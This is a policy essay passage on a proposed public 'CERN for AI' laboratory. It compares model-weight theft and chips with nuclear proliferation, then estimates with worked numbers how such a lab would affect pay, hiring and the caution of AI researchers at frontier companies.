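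Khan later sold Urenco's technology to other countries, including Libya and Iran. The Christian Science Monitor's *The spread of nuclear know-how* reports that Libya ordered parts for 10,000 centrifuges based on a second-generation Urenco design. Iran had about 920 centrifuges of a simpler type. Dennis doubts that anyone in Libya could have used the complete weapons system that Khan apparently promised, and Libya gave up its programme in 2003. Iran built a large enrichment industry. Khan's sales helped Iran far more than Libya, probably because Iran had more engineers who could learn from what it bought.

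A CERN for AI could vet its own researchers carefully and still overlook a translator at a contractor. Many outside firms would probably maintain its software, prepare data and run its buildings. Their staff would need the same vetting as the laboratory's own, repeated as people's circumstances changed.

### How well the analogy fits AI

Advanced chips and fissile material are alike in one important way, which is that know-how is of limited use without them. A leaked bomb design was of little use to a country that could not build or buy something like the plutonium reactors at Hanford, whose construction employed 45,000 people at its peak. A leaked training method is likewise of little use to a group without a data centre. But chip companies sell millions of advanced chips for ordinary business, so a buyer can give an innocent reason for wanting chips much more easily than for wanting plutonium.

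A shortage of chips does much less to protect model weights. Fuchs's diagram saved the Soviet Union some work, but the Soviets still needed four years to build a bomb. Someone who steals model weights skips training, which is the hardest part. With 16 chips like those DeepSeek used, a thief would need about 20 years to repeat V3's training but could run a stolen copy immediately.

Thieves can also copy model weights without removing anything, whereas an inspector can notice if about six kilograms of plutonium, the amount in the Nagasaki bomb, goes missing from a store. A country with one stolen model can run as many copies as it has chips for, but a stolen bomb core is only enough for one bomb. Inspectors who wanted to limit the spread of AI might therefore do better to count chips than to look for missing weights.

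Tacit knowledge probably slows rivals less in AI than it did in nuclear weapons. Bomb designers could run few full tests because they were expensive and politically sensitive, and each explosion destroyed the nearest instruments. AI researchers can run thousands of small experiments, stop them halfway and examine what went wrong. Only the largest training runs are too expensive to repeat often. This may help explain why open-weight models catch up with closed ones in about three to ten months, while the Soviet Union needed four years to catch up even with Fuchs's plans.

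A long pause would also erase less know-how in AI than in nuclear weapons. MacKenzie and Spinardi hope the bomb could be "uninvented" because the skills needed to build it would disappear when the last people who have them retire. A ban like MAGIC's could cause the skills needed to manage large training runs to disappear in a similar way. But anyone who kept the weights of today's models could run them decades later, and models that can do AI research could help a new generation recover the lost skills.

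Urenco later supplied the centrifuges for its plant in New Mexico, which opened in 2010, as "black boxes", so the United States gained an enrichment plant without learning how to make the machines. An AI laboratory does something similar when it keeps a model's weights to itself and gives users only the model's answers. This protects a centrifuge better than a model, because enriched uranium reveals very little about the machine that produced it, while rivals can train their own models on another model's answers, a technique called distillation.

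## Would such a laboratory slow the competition for AI researchers?

Engineers who left Eurochemic had few possible employers because hardly anyone else in Europe was building reprocessing plants, whereas several rich companies would bid for researchers who left a CERN for AI. Some of the laboratory's effects would slow the competition for researchers, while others would intensify it.

### How a new employer changes the market

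Hiring researchers away from companies slows those companies at first. A company that loses the person who plans its training experiments has to postpone work or take someone off another project. Whether this slows the leading developers depends on where the laboratory recruits. Hiring from Google DeepMind's London office would slow one of them, but hiring from Mistral or European universities would not.

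The laboratory could also recruit researchers before they joined a company. Juijn and colleagues think academics have moved to companies largely because they want to test ideas on a scale that universities can't afford. If a public laboratory had enough chips, some academics might go there instead.

Bidding for experienced researchers would mostly raise their pay, because nobody can quickly train more of them. The leading developers could afford to match the offers. Staff account for about a seventh of the budget that Juijn and colleagues drew up, so a developer with similar costs could double everyone's pay by raising its total spending by about a seventh. Universities and small companies couldn't keep up, so they might lose more researchers than the leading developers would. Higher pay would also draw more students into the field, which would speed up AI in the long run.

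Training newcomers increases the number of qualified people looking for work, so companies don't need to compete as hard for each one, and pay may stop rising. But the companies also end up with more researchers, so competition for staff could ease while AI development sped up.

Employees who worry about what their company is building may already want to leave, so the laboratory could recruit them for less money than it would have to offer others. The companies would lose some of their capacity and caution when these people left.

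Only a legal monopoly would stop other employers from competing for the laboratory's researchers. Under a ban like MAGIC's, frontier researchers in the member states would have one possible employer, which could hold down pay and set its own pace. But employers in countries outside the ban could still make offers. Suppose companies in the member states employed 5,000 frontier researchers and the monopoly hired 1,000 of them. The other 4,000 would have valuable skills they couldn't legally use at home, and some would probably move abroad.

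### What companies and governments pay

The best-known offers date from 2025, when Meta was building a new AI team. In June, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's technology chief replied that only a few senior people had received offers that large. The New York Times then reported that Meta had offered a 24-year-old researcher about $250 million over four years.

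After Meta hired several of OpenAI's researchers, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told the remaining staff that the company was reviewing their pay, according to Wired. Most employees earn far less than Meta's most famous recruits, but the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025. A well-funded public laboratory could also lead companies to review their researchers' pay.

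Public employers pay much less. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, advertised pay of £65,000 to £145,000 in *Cyber Security researcher*, with a special allowance making up more than half of the top package. The Alan Turing Institute's October 2026 advert, *Distinguished Scientist, Sovereign Language Modelling*, offers £96,000 to £115,000. *DSIT offers £174k for AI and emerging tech DG* (Dunton, 2026) reports a maximum of £174,000 for the senior British official in charge of AI and other new technology. OpenAI's average stock award alone was about eight times AISI's top package.

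The Centre for Future Generations' plan would narrow this gap by spending an average of €500,000 on each of 3,000 staff. That is about three times AISI's top package, although employees would probably receive less than the laboratory spends on them. It might be enough to compete for many company researchers, but not for those who could get Meta's largest offers. Governments might find it hard to explain why an average employee of the laboratory cost more than twice as much as the official who directs national AI policy.

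In *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, Reddel and Pataki admit that money alone may not be enough and that companies could easily outcompete a public project for talent. They suggest hiring famous scientists first, because other researchers want to work with them. Their examples are Geoffrey Irving and Paul Christiano, who joined the British and American safety institutes. They also say the Commission must be brave enough to recruit people from industry who have built large AI computing clusters. Juijn and colleagues think the head of infrastructure would probably have to come from a large technology company, because few others have the experience. Such people are so scarce that even a few departures could delay a company's next data centre, so their employers would have good reason to pay them to stay.

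### Public institutes as employers

AISI has recruited well despite its pay. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) lists bringing top technical people into government among its main achievements. By mid-2026 AISI had more than 100 technical staff, according to its job advert *Chief Research Officer*.

Faster hiring helped AISI recruit. According to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), these specialists expect to start work about a week after applying. The commission, which regulates hiring for the British civil service, let AISI appoint some of them without the usual open competition. In return, AISI had to give candidates several technical and behavioural interviews and report its appointments. A laboratory with 20 or 30 member states would need a similar exemption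 from each of them, or its own hiring rules.

AISI's record is weaker evidence about a laboratory with 3,000 staff. The first hundred people to accept a large pay cut are probably those who care most about public service, and the next thousand would be harder to persuade. AISI can also offer recruits early access to several companies' unreleased models. It has no legal power to demand that access, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out, so it depends on the companies' goodwill. A public laboratory that hired hundreds of the companies' researchers might lose that goodwill.

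Many of AISI's appointments are also temporary. The Civil Service Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025) shows that the commission approved a 24-month appointment for AISI's head of testing. People on such terms have to think about their next job soon after they start, and companies are an obvious choice. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, reports that Jasmine Wang led a team at AISI before she returned to OpenAI in 2025. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, joined Anthropic the same year. Two cases don't establish how often this happens, but they show that staff move from public institutes to companies as well as the other way.

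### A worked example

Invented numbers can illustrate how long the slowdown in competition might last. Suppose a laboratory hires 300 experienced researchers from companies when it opens, and none after that. It also trains 200 newcomers a year, half of whom join companies at the end of that year while the other half stay in public research. Companies gain 100 people a year, so after three years they have as many researchers as before the laboratory opened, and from the fourth year on they have more.

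However, newcomers at first get less done than the senior people they replace. Suppose a newcomer does a quarter of a senior researcher's work on joining a company, half after one year, three quarters after two and all of it after three. When the companies have hired 300 replacements, those people do the work of only 150 senior researchers. The companies need about four and a half years to make up the full loss.

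| Newcomers who stay in public research | Newcomers who join companies each year | Years until companies regain 300 people | Years until they regain the lost work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | 15 | about 16.5 |
| 75% | 50 | 6 | about 7.5 |
| 50% | 100 | 3 | about 4.5 |
| 25% | 150 | 2 | about 3.5 |

Retention makes a much bigger difference than the newcomers' inexperience, which adds only about a year and a half in each case. But at 90% retention, public research would need 180 new posts a year for the people who stay, or 2,700 by the fifteenth year. At €500,000 each, the 2,700 posts would cost €1.35 billion a year, nearly as much as CERN's annual revenue.

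Senior researchers may also leave. If a tenth of those remaining went back to companies each year, at 50% retention the companies would regain their numbers after about two years and four months instead of three.

The example also leaves out what the newcomers would have done without the laboratory. Suppose 60% of them, or 120 a year, would have trained elsewhere and joined companies anyway. Companies then get 100 people a year from the laboratory instead of 120, so they never make up their loss. But if only 20% would have joined companies, the laboratory gives companies an extra 60 people a year, and they make up their loss in five years. A laboratory that mainly took in AI students already heading for industry would therefore slow the competition more than one that brought physicists and mathematicians into the field.

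Even if a laboratory of this size slowed the leading companies, it would not delay them by much. Suppose they employ 5,000 comparable researchers and their progress is proportional to the number of people working. At 50% retention, they are short of 300 people in the first year, 200 in the second and 100 in the third. That adds up to 600 person-years of work, which 5,000 people do in about six weeks. Allowing for the newcomers' inexperience raises the delay to about ten weeks. The real delay could be shorter, because companies can give some of the missing people's work to AI systems, or longer if the laboratory hired the few people who are hardest to replace.

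### Who would be willing to move?

Yoshua Bengio, one of the scientists who developed modern deep learning, wants more people to leave frontier AI companies. In October, he addressed *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026) to researchers he had trained and others who had built on his work. He argued that the companies' safety efforts do too little to slow a dangerous race, and said he had once ignored warnings about his own research because he wanted to keep doing work he loved.

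AI researchers could go to LawZero, a non-profit laboratory that Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it, so it already resembles a small CERN for AI. That sum would pay 80 people $500,000 a year for five years, with almost nothing left for chips. Bengio says he has a plan to raise billions more, which LawZero would need to hire hundreds of people and give them enough computing power.

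Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported in November that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees also feared that executives would put profit before safety. Mills relied on more than two dozen sources, who may have been more worried than their colleagues, so the report can't show what share of the staff agree.

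In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI research. About a quarter of them would be enough to fill the 300 senior posts in the example.

But signing a statement is much easier than changing jobs. The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, who have more influence where they are than they would have in a new laboratory. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September with a warning about the risks, some of his important colleagues publicly agreed with him but stayed, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Bengio accepts that there are real reasons to stay, above all the information and resources that only company staff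 have. A public laboratory with good access to frontier models and plenty of chips would weaken that reason. If it lacked them, researchers who joined would give up their influence as well as their pay.

### Would they take caution with them?

The main argument against Bengio's call is that companies would become more reckless if their most careful people left. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, says many safety researchers feel trapped because they may take part in enormous harm if they continue, but less conscientious people will replace them if they stop. Benton left for METR, an independent organisation that assesses AI risks.

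Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, and 200 of them would speak up for delaying a dangerous model. If 100 of those 200 leave and only 10 of their 100 replacements would speak up, the number falls to 110. The company works about as fast as before, but 45% fewer of its researchers would speak up for a delay.

How much this matters depends on whether managers listen to cautious employees. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company had delayed the start of training for a recent model to allow for more security, and OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases. Cautious employees probably had some influence on those decisions. But OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni, who all worked on safety there, and they say their dismissal has made former colleagues afraid to speak. That is their side of a dispute, but if they are right, cautious people who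 stay may have less influence than you would expect from their numbers.

The argument also creates a problem for anyone who hopes to slow companies by hiring their safety staff. Losing them won't slow development if companies can easily replace them, and if companies can't, safety research will suffer first. A laboratory that wanted to slow the race would do better to recruit the engineers who make models more capable and leave most of the safety researchers where they are, but Bengio's appeal is likely to work best on the safety researchers.

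Some safety work, such as the training method behind ChatGPT, makes models easier to sell, so losing the people who do it could delay a release. People who leave can also do work their employers might not allow, such as publishing criticism or testing several companies' models. Benton argues that the public can't see what happens at the frontier, and expects independent assessors to help change that. For people like him, a tester such as AISI or METR may be a better place to work than another laboratory that builds models.

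### The case that it would only add a competitor

The August 2026 LessWrong critique argues that the idea is a distraction for governments and predicts that, without a pause, a new laboratory would stay two or three model generations behind. It suggests that merging the leading companies could improve safety if they also paused, but says their heads have too much ego to merge and even Mistral would resist joining. Without a merger, a government-funded laboratory would add one more developer.

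The author also believes that AI safety lacks political will and enforcement more than it lacks research, so the critique puts binding limits and inspectors first. The author concedes that readers who reject the critique's premises might reach a different conclusion, and would support a merger combined with a pause if one were really on offer.

If the laboratory trails the leading companies, as forecast, it would also do little to slow the competition for researchers. It would bid for them like any other developer, but ambitious people who learned their skills there would leave to work with the best models at those companies. Retention would then be closer to 25% than to 90%, and the companies in the example would be back to their original number of researchers within two or three years.

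In October, Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio joined 400 scientists in calling for the critique's preferred alternative, an international AI regulator (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). But Bengio also runs LawZero, so he evidently thinks public research would still be worthwhile with a regulator in place. Inspectors need technical staff who don't depend on the companies, and a public laboratory could train them.

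Supporters' best reply is that the laboratory should work on different methods from those AI companies use. Juijn and colleagues agree that Europe shouldn't try to beat American companies at their current methods, and propose three to ten research programmes on approaches that companies neglect, such as systems with mathematical guarantees about what they can do. Private developers mostly copy each other, so one group trying something else could add more than another group doing the same work. The laboratory could also hire more mathematicians and specialists in formal verification, for whom AI companies might compete less fiercely.

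Bengio makes a similar case for his alternative design, Scientist AI, which is meant to predict honestly rather than pursue goals. He argues in *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, a podcast page, that it need not cost more than today's designs and might be more capable. Critics reply that frontier AI advances so fast, and is so expensive to match, that Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter.

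This reply is convincing for a laboratory that sticks to neglected research, but Juijn and colleagues don't fully follow their own advice. They would also let the laboratory train large models like those already on the market, and they want it to have enough chips to match the leading companies. Reddel and Pataki go further and suggest that the project could win the EU a share of the market worth trillions of euros. It could hardly do that without competing with the companies for customers and staff.

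If the laboratory got a neglected method to work, companies would compete to hire the people who understood it, almost all of whom would be at the laboratory. Juijn and colleagues suggest that if the laboratory failed, the EU could recover much of its investment by renting the chips to private companies and academics. The companies would then gain computing power, and probably some of the staff as well.

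### Staying or going home

To slow the competition for AI researchers, a CERN for AI would have to keep them away from companies, either by persuading them to stay or by barring them from joining a rival. CERN's member states benefit largely because people leave, and many CERN alumni go into industry. A CERN for AI therefore can't copy CERN's staff rotation and also slow the competition much, unless most of the people who leave go somewhere other than a frontier company.

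Researchers trained at the laboratory could return home to public jobs. Suppose that of the 200 newcomers who finish each year, 50 join companies, 50 stay at the laboratory and 100 return to universities and public institutes in the member states. The companies would then need six years to replace the 300 people they lost, while ten member states would each get ten trained researchers a year. But researchers may not stay in those public jobs for long. If a tenth of them moved to companies each year, the companies would replace the 300 after about four and a half years.

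Pay is only part of the reason people might move on. Juijn and colleagues report that 71% of AI researchers who went to graduate school in Europe still work there, while more than 13% have gone to the United States. They suspect that Europe keeps a smaller share of its very best researchers. Researchers from countries without enough chips would also have nowhere at home to use their skills, as happened to the Eurochemic engineers. The laboratory could let them keep using its computers and models from their home countries, as CERN does with its data, if its security rules allowed it.

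Barring staff from joining rivals would be harder. California's courts would be reluctant to enforce a non-compete clause, and a promise by companies not to hire the laboratory's staff could break competition law. Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe had agreed not to recruit from one another, and in 2015 they settled a lawsuit by their employees for $415 million. Benton notes that companies that agreed to slow down together would face a similar legal risk. Governments could grant an exemption, but researchers would be less willing to join a laboratory that limited their later careers.

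Member states might not agree on which departures to prevent. France has Mistral, and might be pleased if a researcher trained at public expense went to work there. A country without a large AI developer would gain little from that move, and would probably prefer her to come home and teach. Anyone who wanted the laboratory to slow the race would count her move to Mistral as a loss, because another company would gain a researcher who knew how to build frontier models.
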